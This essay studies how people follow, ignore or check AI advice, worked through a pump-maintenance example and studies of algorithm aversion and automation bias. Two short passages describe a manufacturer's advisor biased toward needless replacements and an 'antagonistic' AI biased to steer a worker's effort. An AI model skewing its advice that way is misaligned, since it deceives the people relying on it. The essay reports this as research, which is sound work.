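Reasons take time to check. Suppose a full inspection takes four hours and checking the advisor's reasons takes two. Over 100 pumps, the engineer with opaque advice spends 160 hours on 40 full inspections and makes about 17 wrong decisions. With checkable advice, she spends 200 hours checking reasons and 45 hours on full inspections, and makes about 10 wrong decisions. Checkable advice therefore takes 85 more hours and avoids 6.4 mistakes, or about 13 hours per mistake avoided. That is worthwhile if a mistake can stop production. If checking takes only one hour, checkable advice also saves time, because she does far fewer full inspections.

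But the engineer might not check the answers. Compared with accepting every checkable answer unchecked, checking takes 245 more hours and prevents only 3.6 mistakes, or about 68 hours per mistake. She has good reason to skip it if she has to find the time herself and someone else's budget covers the breakdowns. If she skips it, the team is right 86% of the time, but it would have been right 92% of the time if she had accepted the accurate advisor's answers unchecked. Before choosing checkable advice, the plant should make sure that she has time to check it.

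Team accuracy also counts every mistake equally, but a breakdown may cost ten times as much as an unnecessary replacement. Suppose the 16.8 mistakes with opaque advice include 2 breakdowns, and the 10.4 mistakes with checkable advice include 3. If an unnecessary replacement costs 1 unit, the mistakes cost 14.8 + 20 = 34.8 units with opaque advice and 7.4 + 30 = 37.4 with checkable advice. Checkable advice is then the worse choice, even though it leads to fewer mistakes. This could happen if the most dangerous kind of wear shows up in the motor's current but not in any reading the engineer can take.

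Unequal stakes also change which advice is best for a single pump. If a breakdown costs ten times as much as a needless replacement, the engineer should replace the pump whenever the chance of failure is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. An advisor that puts the chance of failure at 15% should therefore recommend replacing the pump. If it says only "keep" because the pump will probably last, the engineer cannot account for the stakes. She could if it gave her the probability, even without reasons.

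### When the parties want different things

The calculation assumes that everyone involved wants the right decision. That may not hold if the pump's manufacturer supplies the advisor and earns money from every replacement. The plant might then insist on a model simple enough to read in full, even if it is somewhat less accurate, so that it can check the advice for bias toward replacement.

In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) work out when it is wasteful to insist on a model simple enough to check. In their setup, a regulator oversees a lender whose prediction model is too complex to describe completely. The regulator can either require a simple model that it understands fully, or allow a complex one and set conditions on a short description of it, such as how strongly a few key variables affect the predictions.

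They prove that allowing the complex model is better if the difference between what the lender wants and what the regulator wants is easier to describe in a few variables than the regulator's own ideal model is, and that requiring a simple model is better if the reverse is true. They also prove that the best short description of a model focuses on that difference rather than on summarising the model's average behaviour as fully as possible.

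The manufacturer's advisor might recommend replacing pumps too early once their warranty has run out. The plant then needs to know how the warranty affects the recommendations, but the rest of the model can stay complex. If the bias could be hidden in any of forty readings, and three rules would predict failures almost as well, the plant should insist on the three rules.

Blattner and colleagues tested their argument on about 300,000 credit records, using a simulated lender whose model had more than 500 variables. With no conditions on its model, the lender was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve applicants who did not belong to an ethnic or racial minority than applicants who did. Setting conditions on a general description of the model reduced the gap to 0.9 points, and setting them on a description aimed at group differences reduced it almost to zero. Requiring a very simple model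 reduced the gap by only 1.0 point and made the predictions considerably worse.

Their regulator approves a whole model before anyone uses it, while the engineer has to judge one answer at a time. The regulator also needs to know in advance where the conflict is. Within those limits, the result is a strong argument against giving up accuracy to make everything readable when only one thing is a concern.

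The engineer may also have her own interests. If the manager blames her for breakdowns but never for needless replacements, she may replace pumps regardless of what she finds. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) models a manager who can either act on an algorithm's prediction or pass the decision to someone with interests like hers. Passing the decision on helps only if what that person knows could lead her to either choice, and the manager would agree with her each time. Otherwise, requiring a human decision can make the results worse, and so can giving her the most informative algorithm available.

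### Whether better advice makes people careless

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) also proposes a reason to prefer a less accurate advisor, one unrelated to explanations. In its model, a person can work to find out which option is best, and an AI may find out as well. The person's work matters mainly when the AI fails, so she works less as the AI improves.

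In a simple version of the model, the AI finds the best option with probability E, and the person finds it with probability e at a cost to her of e²/2. Finding it is worth 1 to her and to her employer alike. An extra unit of effort gains her 1 − E, because the AI would have found the answer anyway in the other cases. She therefore chooses e = 1 − E, and together they succeed with probability

e + (1 − e)E = 1 − E + E²

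Without an AI, the worker always succeeds. With an AI that succeeds half the time, she works half as hard, and she and the AI together fail in a quarter of cases. Only a perfect AI brings their success rate back to 100%. An employer in this position might prefer a worse AI, or none. Athey and colleagues also describe an "antagonistic" AI, which an employer biases towards choices the worker dislikes so that she works harder to avoid them. They show that a better AI is always preferable if the worker's effort responds only weakly to the AI's quality.

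In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess job applicants' mathematical ability. Some had an AI that was right 85% of the time, some had one that was right 75% of the time, and some had none. Those with an AI knew which kind they had. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent more time on each application than those with the stronger one, and judged applicants more accurately on a ten-point scale that included the recruiter's confidence. The difference in how often their decisions were right was too small to be sure of. Most of the weaker AI's benefit came from experienced recruiters. On average, recruiters with either AI did better than those with none.

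A larger and newer experiment suggests the opposite. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked 1,501 people to judge whether statements were true, and showed them an AI's probability for each one. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%, but this loss of effort was too small to justify hiding or blurring the AI's assessment. People were right 73.5% of the time when they saw the probabilities, and the researchers predicted that they would be right 67.3% of the time without them. In a second experiment, the results were within 1.6 percentage points of the researchers' predictions.

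The two results may differ partly because a separate probability for each statement let people save their effort for the doubtful ones, whereas the recruiters knew only how often their AI was right overall. A plant that worries about careless engineers should try showing them which answers the advisor is unsure about before it buys a less accurate advisor.

Reasons do not necessarily keep people alert either. *Attribution and Persuasion* (2024) gives an example in which a person who has received an AI's advice can pay for one more piece of evidence. She is more likely to do so when she cannot interpret the AI, and her final decisions are more accurate as a result. An engineer who has read a convincing account of worn bearings may see no need to open the pump, though she might have opened it if the AI had said only "replace."

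## Estimating whether the person will follow an unexplained answer

In the pump calculation, opaque advice was better only if the engineer followed it more than about 89% of the time. Psychologists have measured how often people follow a formula or a computer, and the rates are usually lower than that. They also vary so widely that an average is a poor estimate for any particular engineer.

### Experts who rejected better formulas

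The psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared forecasts made by expert judgement with forecasts made by a formula. Meehl reviewed 20 studies, on subjects such as academic performance and parole violations, and the formulas did better than the people. Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies in 2000 and found that algorithms were 10% more accurate on average.

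Many experts did not believe Meehl. The formulas were often simple sums that anyone could read, so opacity alone can't explain their disbelief. For decades, most of the evidence that people distrust algorithms consisted of stories about how experts reacted to Meehl's work.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people give up on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In their first experiment, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. About a quarter of the participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts and the true results, a quarter made 15 forecasts themselves and saw the results, a quarter did both, and the rest did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid according to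 the accuracy of the model's forecasts or their own for ten new students.

The model was more accurate than people in all five experiments. People's errors were almost twice as large as the model's when ranking US states by number of airline passengers. Yet in all four experiments that varied what people saw beforehand, those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it. Of the people who had seen both sets of forecasts, 83% had seen the model outperform the human.

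People judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.49 among those who had seen only the model's. Seeing their own mistakes lowered people's confidence in themselves only from 2.70 to 2.47, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Unrealistic expectations may be part of the reason. People who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got 6 right. The accurate pump advisor is right 92% of the time, so its first mistake comes on average at about the twelfth or thirteenth pump, and an engineer who uses it regularly will soon see it fail.

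Some people still rely on a model after seeing it make mistakes. In one airline experiment, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 55% of those who had seen it perform bet on it, compared with 63% of those who had not.

### Letting people adjust the answer

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tested whether people would be more willing to use a model if they could adjust its forecasts. They asked 288 people to predict school students' percentiles on a mathematics test and told them that the model's forecasts missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose the model when they had to use its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

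People chose the model more often when they could adjust its forecasts, but the size of the allowed adjustment hardly mattered. In a later experiment with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they couldn't adjust its forecasts, compared with 71% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 71% with a limit of 5, and 68% with a limit of 2. People with the tightest limit moved the forecasts by only 1.33 percentiles on average, so their forecasts were almost as accurate as the model's.

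Letting people change forecasts by any amount was riskier. In an airline experiment, 77% of people chose the model when they could completely overrule 10 of its 20 forecasts, but they ended up no more accurate than people who could change nothing. Some of them made large changes, and those who rejected the model made poor forecasts on their own. In a fourth experiment, people who had been able to adjust forecasts were more tolerant of the model's errors and more willing to use it again.

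An engineer can't adjust the answer "replace" by two percent. But the accurate advisor could instead estimate how many weeks until the pump fails, and the plant could let her move the replacement date by a few days. That might raise the follow rate, although it wouldn't help her tell which answers are wrong.

### People who prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. They asked people for an estimate, gave them advice, and let them revise the estimate. They then calculated the *weight on advice*:

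(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the engineer expects a pump to last 40 weeks, the advisor estimates 20, and she settles on 34, she has moved 6 of the 20 weeks toward the advisor's estimate, so the weight is 30%. It would be 0% if she ignored the advice and 100% if she adopted it completely.

In an experiment by Logg and colleagues, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, then could revise their guesses after receiving advice. All of them received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound too low. Those who thought it came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45% of the way toward it on average, compared with 30% for those who thought it came from other people. The results were similar for predicting the popularity of songs (37% against 21%) and romantic attraction (38% against 26%). On average, 119 researchers asked to guess the result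 of the attraction experiment expected people to prefer human advice.

People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still use it too little. In a further experiment, the algorithm's advice combined the estimates of 314 people, so participants would have done best to replace their own guesses with it. They moved only 34% of the way towards it. They moved 24% of the way towards advice from one other person, for which the ideal was about 50%.

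### Why the experiments disagree

Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. People in the 2015 experiments who had not seen the model perform were not averse to it either; according to Logg and colleagues, they preferred it to human judgement or were indifferent. The two papers therefore mostly describe different stages of using an advisor, and an engineer's enthusiasm in the first week is weak evidence of what she will do in the third month.

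Whether people follow an algorithm also depends on the alternative. Logg and colleagues gave 403 people the airline task from the 2015 paper, without showing them any past forecasts. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, but only 66% did when it was their own. Both groups had about the same confidence in the algorithm, but people trusted their own estimates more than a stranger's. The engineer always compares the advisor with herself, so 66% is the more relevant figure.

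Expertise further lowers the chance that a person will follow an unexplained answer. Logg and colleagues gave four estimation tasks to 301 members of the public and 70 US national security professionals. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and they made less accurate forecasts than the public when both had an algorithm's advice.

In a yes-or-no decision, a low weight can make advice useless. In the earlier case, the engineer should replace a pump once its chance of failure is above about 9%. Suppose she puts that chance at 5% and the advisor puts it at 30%. If she gives the advice a weight of 40%, her estimate rises to 15% and she replaces the pump. If she gives it a weight of 10%, her estimate rises only to 7.5% and she keeps the pump, as she would have done without the advice.

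The evidence on subjective tasks is less consistent. Logg and colleagues found that people preferred algorithms even for predicting attraction, but earlier studies found that people preferred their friends' recommendations of books and films. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to explain such conflicts in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, a meta-analysis that statistically combined 163 earlier studies. They proposed that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and think the decision doesn't call for attention to the individual case. When both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50. An engineer who believes that every pump behaves differently may therefore prefer a human's advice, even if she admires the AI advisor's record.

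People are more willing to follow an algorithm when the task is hard. Input's *researchers have found people trust algorithms over humans* describes a test in which 1,500 people considered estimates of crowd sizes in photographs. The larger the crowd, the more they favoured the algorithm. In one of the 2015 experiments, people were less likely to choose the model when they could be paid for rougher answers, apparently because they felt more confident about their own forecasts.

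### Accurate recommendations that people did not understand

*Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compares how well people and a computer predict which jokes someone will find funny. In one of the studies, described in a Valley News column by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2016), 61 pairs of visitors to a Chicago museum, mostly friends or relatives, each rated 12 jokes. Each person then saw four of their partner's ratings and predicted the other eight. A program that used ratings from 454 people predicted those eight more accurately. *It's No Joke* (2020) reports that in a study of 75 pairs, the algorithm was 61% accurate and people were 57% accurate.

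People were still reluctant to rely on the program, partly because a human recommender seemed easier to understand. When the researchers explained more fully how the program worked, people felt they understood it better and became more willing to use it. The explanation described the general method of learning from many other people's tastes. It gave no reasons for recommending a particular joke, so nobody could have used it to find a bad recommendation.

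For the plant, this suggests distinguishing an explanation that makes the engineer more willing to follow the advisor from one that helps her tell when it is wrong. A page on how the accurate advisor compares each pump with thousands of others might do the first without reducing the advisor's accuracy, but it would make her more willing to follow the wrong answers too.

### Whether aversion persists with language models

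Meta-analyses from 2025 suggest that general aversion to AI is weak. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades and found an average preference for humans of 0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, about 42% of people judging an AI respond more favourably than the average person judging a human. According to the paper, resistance depends strongly on context, is changing rapidly and often results from how researchers study it. Only 67 of the 440 results measured behaviour, which determines the follow rate. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2025) combined 943 results on customers' reactions and found that people may be sceptical of robots, chatbots and algorithms but value their performance.

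People who only judge advice may react differently from people who have to act on it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis that separated the two groups and found that the decision-makers strongly preferred human advice. A survey that asks engineers whether they like the AI advisor could therefore overestimate how often they will follow it.

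These averages cover robots, chatbots and older algorithms, so they don't show how people who use language models every day treat the models' advice. In *The Decision to Verify*, a more direct test, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six difficult factual questions and showed them a chatbot's answers, three right and three wrong. Participants could also search the web or ask another AI, and the researchers recorded the pages they visited. Some people checked regardless of the answer, while others trusted the chatbot by default. Their prior trust in chatbots had more influence on whether they checked than anything about the answer. Checking was sensible here because the chatbot was wrong half the time, but someone with the same habit would also spend hours checking a much better advisor.

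Good advice from a language model can fail to influence a decision for other reasons. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews a study in which members of the public used language models to work out what was wrong in medical scenarios. Participants identified the relevant conditions less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people who used their ordinary sources. The gap between participants and models need not be due to aversion, because people may misread the reply or leave out details when they describe a case.

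On this evidence, a developer should no longer assume that people will reject advice because it comes from an AI, but even with AI in wide use, some people still don't follow its advice. Those most likely to reject it are experienced people who have an answer of their own and have seen the advisor fail, and the engineer may well be one of them.

Asking a language model how far people trust algorithms may not help. In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026), eight models rated their trust in human experts and in algorithms for 27 tasks, on a scale from 1 to 100. All eight rated the experts higher, by between 5 and 31 points on average. The models then saw ten predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm, and had to bet on either the expert or the algorithm. One source was right 90% of the time and the other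 50%. The expert was the better predictor in half of the trials, but the models bet on the algorithm about 70% of the time when predicting students' performance. For heart disease, they chose the algorithm 53% of the time and the expert 35%.

The main results come from mid-2024 models, so newer ones may behave differently. But a model's statements about trust did not even predict its own choices, which is a reason to estimate the follow rate from what the engineer has done.

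### Measuring one person's follow rate

The average follow rate can differ from every individual's rate. If 66% of people choose an algorithm for every case and the rest choose it for none, the average is 66%, but each person's rate is either 0% or 100%. Because the plant has only one engineer, it needs to know her rate.

The advisor can find out by having her write down her own answer before she sees the advice. Suppose she does this for 100 pumps, and she is right 70% of the time while the advisor is right 92% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 67 pumps. If she switches to the advisor's answer on 11 of the other 33, her final decision matches the advice on 78 pumps, which looks like a follow rate of 78%.

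But on 67 of those pumps she would have made the same decision without the advisor. The pump calculation requires the share of cases in which she lets the advice determine her decision, and the best estimate of that is 11 out of 33, or 33%. With that follow rate, team accuracy is about 77%. Using 78% in the formula instead would give 87%.

With only 33 disagreements in the sample, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 20% and 50%. That is precise enough here, because the whole range is far below the break-even rate.

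### Signs that she will ignore the answer, and cheaper remedies

Before there is a record like this, an advisor can look for signs in the conversation and in the history of the case:

- The engineer has recently caught the advisor in a mistake.
- She has long experience with pumps and has already given a different answer.
- She thinks the question is easy, or that this pump is an exception.
- She can only accept the answer whole or reject it.

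Any of these makes it worth trying to raise the follow rate before giving up accuracy. Showing her that the advisor has a better record than she does is an unreliable way to do this. In the 2015 experiments, most people who saw both records saw the model outperform them and still became less willing to use it.

The evidence for limited adjustment is better, and a short account of how the advisor works takes little effort to try. The advisor can also mark the answers it is unsure about. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites an experiment by DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues in which warnings and endorsements helped people adjust an AI's forecasts in unusual cases. The warnings need to be specific. Blanchard and colleagues found weak and mixed evidence for general statements that an AI can make mistakes, but more promising results for descriptions of where it tends to fail.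 If the engineer knows that the advisor does badly on pumps with new flowmeters, one mistake on such a pump gives her less reason to distrust its answers about other pumps.

These remedies may not be enough. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) combined 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion and found an overall effect of 0.23. If that is a difference in standard deviations, it would raise a follow rate of 60% to about 69%, and team accuracy with opaque advice from 83% to 85%. The engineer would still make better decisions with the checkable advisor, at almost 90% accuracy, as long as she notices half of its mistakes.

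## Estimating whether the person will notice a wrong answer

The pump calculation assumed that the engineer notices half of the checkable advisor's wrong answers. Most of the relevant experiments are in medicine. Researchers gave clinicians wrong advice on purpose or counted how often clinicians followed an AI's own mistakes, and the clinicians usually caught fewer than half of the errors.

### Acting on wrong advice and missing what the advisor missed

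*Automation bias* means relying on an automated system's output, or the lack of a warning from it, instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to a *commission error*, in which a person acts on wrong advice, as when the engineer replaces a sound pump because the advisor recommended it. It can also lead to an *omission error*, in which a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. If the plant uses the advisor as an alarm, a bearing may wear out while the engineer waits for a warning.

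*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment in which people used software that warns of mistakes in prescriptions. They acted on some incorrect warnings and overlooked mistakes that triggered no warning. But they made far fewer mistakes when the warnings were correct, so the software was still useful.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes a study of omission errors. Ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without an AI's prompts. In the cases the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% of the cancers when working alone and 39% when using the AI. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but the drop is large.

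An answer of "keep" gives the engineer nothing to do, so it is much like getting no answer. A wrong "keep" is also the mistake that leads to a breakdown.

### Why people stop looking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain both errors mainly by attention. When an engineer has to divide her attention among several jobs, the one an automated system already handles is the easiest to neglect. In their review, they found that this complacency appears in experts as well as beginners when other tasks compete for attention, and that simple practice doesn't cure it. They argue that automation bias depends on similar processes. A person who has the advisor's answer looks less carefully at the readings that might contradict it.

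*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011) reviews 74 studies and lists factors that may increase or reduce the bias, including inexperience with the task, mental load, trust in the system and interface design. The evidence on several of these factors conflicts. For example, neither harder tasks nor interruptions made any difference in the prescribing experiment, although we would expect both to matter if the bias depends on attention.

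An advisor's good record can make a person less likely to notice a wrong answer. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* cites research suggesting that people question automation less once it seems to be right at least 70% of the time. Both pump advisors are well above that level.

Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. In a later trial that Sánchez reviews, all 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI, but those who received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, by Vicente and Matute, found that warnings reduced the influence of a biased AI in a medical task,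 so a warning can evidently help even if it doesn't remove the bias.

### Experiments with wrong advice

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked clinicians to judge from written cases whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers recruited doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, showed them nine cases each, and randomly assigned 226 of them to see explanations with the AI's predictions and 231 to see predictions alone.

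Clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with a standard AI and its explanations, but fell by 11.3 points when the AI was systematically biased. The explanations, based on the patients' images, did not reverse the drop.

In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which Sánchez also reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. They believed that a new AI was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The radiologists' accuracy depended heavily on the suggestion:

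| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

No patient's care depended on these ratings, which may have made the radiologists less careful. In another experiment, the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

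Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a real AI that made its own mistakes. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the AI's estimate. They counted an answer as correct if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the level that a common genetic test requires.

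In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, the expert moved their estimate across the 25% threshold to the same side as the AI's. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 overturned a correct judgment, so the automation bias rate was about 7% of all assessments with AI. On average, the experts' estimates were still closer to the truth with the AI than without it.

For half of the images, the experts had a ten-second countdown. They overturned 19 correct judgments with the countdown and 19 without it, so time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it did make them larger. The final estimates missed by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, probably because people in a hurry moved further towards the AI's estimate. With only 19 cases in each group, the size of the difference is uncertain.

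Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, report a much lower rate of harm. Eight pathologists each diagnosed 658 cases twice, once with an AI's prediction and once without, at least four weeks apart. They were right 83.2% of the time alone and 91.7% with the AI. A pathologist was right alone but wrong with the AI in only 32 of the 5,264 pairs of readings, or 0.6%.

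### Why the rates differ so much

The rate of harm in the lung trial was low (0.6%) mainly because the AI was seldom wrong. The pathologists were not very alert to its mistakes. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 readings, and the pathologist reached the right diagnosis in only 26 of them (22%). In 93 others, the final diagnosis matched the AI's mistake.

To count as harm, a pathologist's mistake also had to replace a correct judgment made when working alone. In 81 of the 93 readings that matched the AI's mistake, the pathologist had been wrong alone too. The other 12 went from right to wrong. Another 20 readings went from right to wrong without agreeing with the AI, but most of these may reflect ordinary inconsistency between two readings of the same slide.

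The engineer's figures show how much the AI's accuracy matters when her vigilance stays the same. Suppose she notices half of an advisor's mistakes, and would have been right on her own about half of the pumps it gets wrong. The checkable advisor is wrong about 140 pumps in every 1,000. She accepts 70 of those wrong answers, and 35 of them overturn a judgment she would have got right, so the rate of harm is 3.5%. With an advisor that is wrong about only 23 pumps in 1,000, as often as the AI in the lung trial, the rate is 0.6%.

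Some studies instead compare people who receive wrong advice with people who receive none. Goddard and colleagues found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. If the engineer misjudges 30% of pumps without advice, the same increase would have her misjudge about 38% when the advice is wrong. This comparison measures the harm done by wrong advice. That harm can be small even if people rarely notice mistakes, because they would have got many of the same cases wrong without advice.

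For the pump calculation, we need the share of the advisor's wrong answers that the engineer rejects. The closest figures above are the 22% from the lung trial and the right-hand column of the mammogram table. They slightly understate how often people reject wrong advice, because someone can reject a wrong answer and then choose another wrong one.

### Whether the human check adds anything

An engineer who checks an advisor's answers will correct some of its mistakes and spoil some of its right answers. Let p be the advisor's accuracy and a her accuracy alone. Suppose she rejects a share d of its wrong answers and a share r of its right ones. Her check makes the final decisions more accurate than the advisor's own answers only if

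a × d × (1 − p) > (1 − a) × r × p

The left side is the share of cases in which she corrects a mistake, and the right side is the share in which she introduces one. If she is right 70% of the time alone and rejects 5% of right answers, the share of mistakes she must notice to break even depends on the advisor:

| Advisor's accuracy | Share of its mistakes she must notice |
|---|---|
| 86% | 13% |
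| 92% | 25% |
| 95% | 41% |
| 98% | More than 100% |

With an advisor that is 98% accurate, she would make the results slightly worse even if she noticed every mistake. Out of 1,000 pumps, she would correct 14 of the advisor's 20 mistakes but change about 15 of its right answers to wrong ones.

The lung trial shows the same pattern with real people. The AI's displayed predictions were right 97.7% of the time, about six percentage points higher than the pathologists who could see them. The pathologists corrected 26 of the AI's mistakes but reached a wrong diagnosis about 350 times when the AI was right. However, an AI's accuracy on one set of cases may not carry over to others. When the researchers tested the same system on consecutive patients, it wrongly predicted that cancer had spread to the lymph nodes in 95 of 300 patients whose cancer had not spread there.

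Trials of language models have had similar results. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases and let half of the physicians use GPT-4. Sánchez reports that the median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have written poor prompts, held on to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial did not test these explanations.

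*AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises two later trials. In the first, also by Goh and colleagues, physicians made better decisions about patient care with GPT-4 but took longer, and they did no better than GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, some physicians consulted the AI before forming an opinion and others used it for a second opinion. Both groups did better than physicians with conventional resources, but collaboration did not beat the AI alone, though this doesn't show that the physicians made the AI's answers worse.

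In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people with an AI did better on average than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The losses were in decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to gain when people alone did better than the AI, and to lose when the AI did better.

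### When the person knows something the advisor doesn't

The person's check may be valuable in some cases even if these averages don't show it. In Goh and colleagues' diagnostic trial, physicians worked from a written case description, so they had no patient to examine and little information that GPT-4 lacked. The engineer may well have information that the advisor lacks, as with the new flowmeter.

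Suppose she knows a relevant fact of this kind about 50 pumps in every 1,000. On those 50, the advisor is right 40% of the time and she is right 90% of the time. On the other 950, the advisor is right about 900 times, so its overall accuracy is 92%. If she overrules it only on the 50 pumps, the team is right 94.5% of the time. If she also ignores its advice on 40% of the rest, the team is right only 85.1% of the time, which is worse than the advisor alone.

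The reply is sound, but it justifies a narrower check than people usually make. The engineer improves on a highly accurate advisor if she overrules it only when she can name a fact it didn't have, but she makes things worse if she overrules it whenever its answer feels wrong. An advisor can help by listing the information it used, even if it can't explain how it weighed it.

### Whether people lose the skill to check

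An engineer who has used an advisor for years may become worse at judging pumps on her own. There is still little direct evidence of this kind of decline. Sánchez searched four databases in July and August 2026 for studies of how physicians perform without AI after getting used to it, and found one.

In that study, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI to point out adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after. The drop remained after statistical adjustment for other differences.

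The researchers did not assign the AI at random, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss of skill lasts. The AI only marked suspicious spots, so the study can't show whether advice with reasons would have preserved more of the doctors' skill.

The drop was about a fifth of the original rate. If the engineer's ability to notice wrong answers fell by the same proportion, from 50% to 40%, and her accuracy when working alone fell from 70% to 64%, team accuracy with the checkable advisor would fall from 89.6% to about 88.0%. The drop would be larger with opaque advice that she follows 60% of the time, from 83.2% to 80.8%, because she would decide many more pumps by herself. Loss of skill is therefore a poor argument for opaque advice unless she follows nearly all of it.

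### What figure to assume

An advisor that hasn't measured how often a person notices its wrong answers should assume that she will notice about a quarter of them, which is close to the rate for the lung pathologists and the less experienced radiologists. For a very experienced person, 45% is reasonable. The pump calculation assumed one half, which was optimistic.

The assumption that the engineer rejects only 5% of right answers was probably optimistic too. In the lung trial, pathologists made a wrong diagnosis in about 7% of the readings where the AI was right, so they rejected at least that share of right answers. If the engineer notices 25% of wrong answers and rejects 7% of right ones, the team is right 86.6% of the time with the checkable advisor, barely more often than the advisor alone. That is still better than the 83.2% she gets with opaque advice if she follows it 60% of the time.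 But opaque advice is now better if she follows it more than about 76% of the time, compared with 89% under the original assumptions.

A higher estimate makes sense when the answer is easy to check. Sánchez suggests that AI has helped in breast screening and colonoscopy because it points to a spot the doctor can quickly inspect, whereas checking a language model's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. Nobody has directly tested Sánchez's explanation. If it is right, an engineer who can confirm a vibration reading in two minutes should catch more mistakes than one who has to repeat the whole analysis.

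The figure should be lower for problems the advisor doesn't flag, and the plant should estimate that figure separately because breakdowns cost much more than needless replacements. It should also be lower if the engineer doesn't check every answer. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of health professionals who use AI to draft documents, found that they verified about 70% of the drafted content on average, and that those who trusted the tools more checked less. If the engineer checks 70% of the answers and notices half of the mistakes in them, she notices only 35% of all mistakes.

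A person's confidence is a poor guide to whether they will notice a wrong answer. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. The clinicians were more confident with the AI, even in cases where they had changed a correct answer to an incorrect one.

A direct measurement takes many cases because wrong answers are scarce. In 100 pump decisions, the checkable advisor makes about 14 mistakes. If the engineer notices 4 of them, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 55%. The plant can get a better estimate by having her judge old cases with known outcomes, some paired with wrong advice. The wrong answers should be about as rare as they are in normal use, since she may become more suspicious than she would be at work if she sees a mistake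 in every third case.

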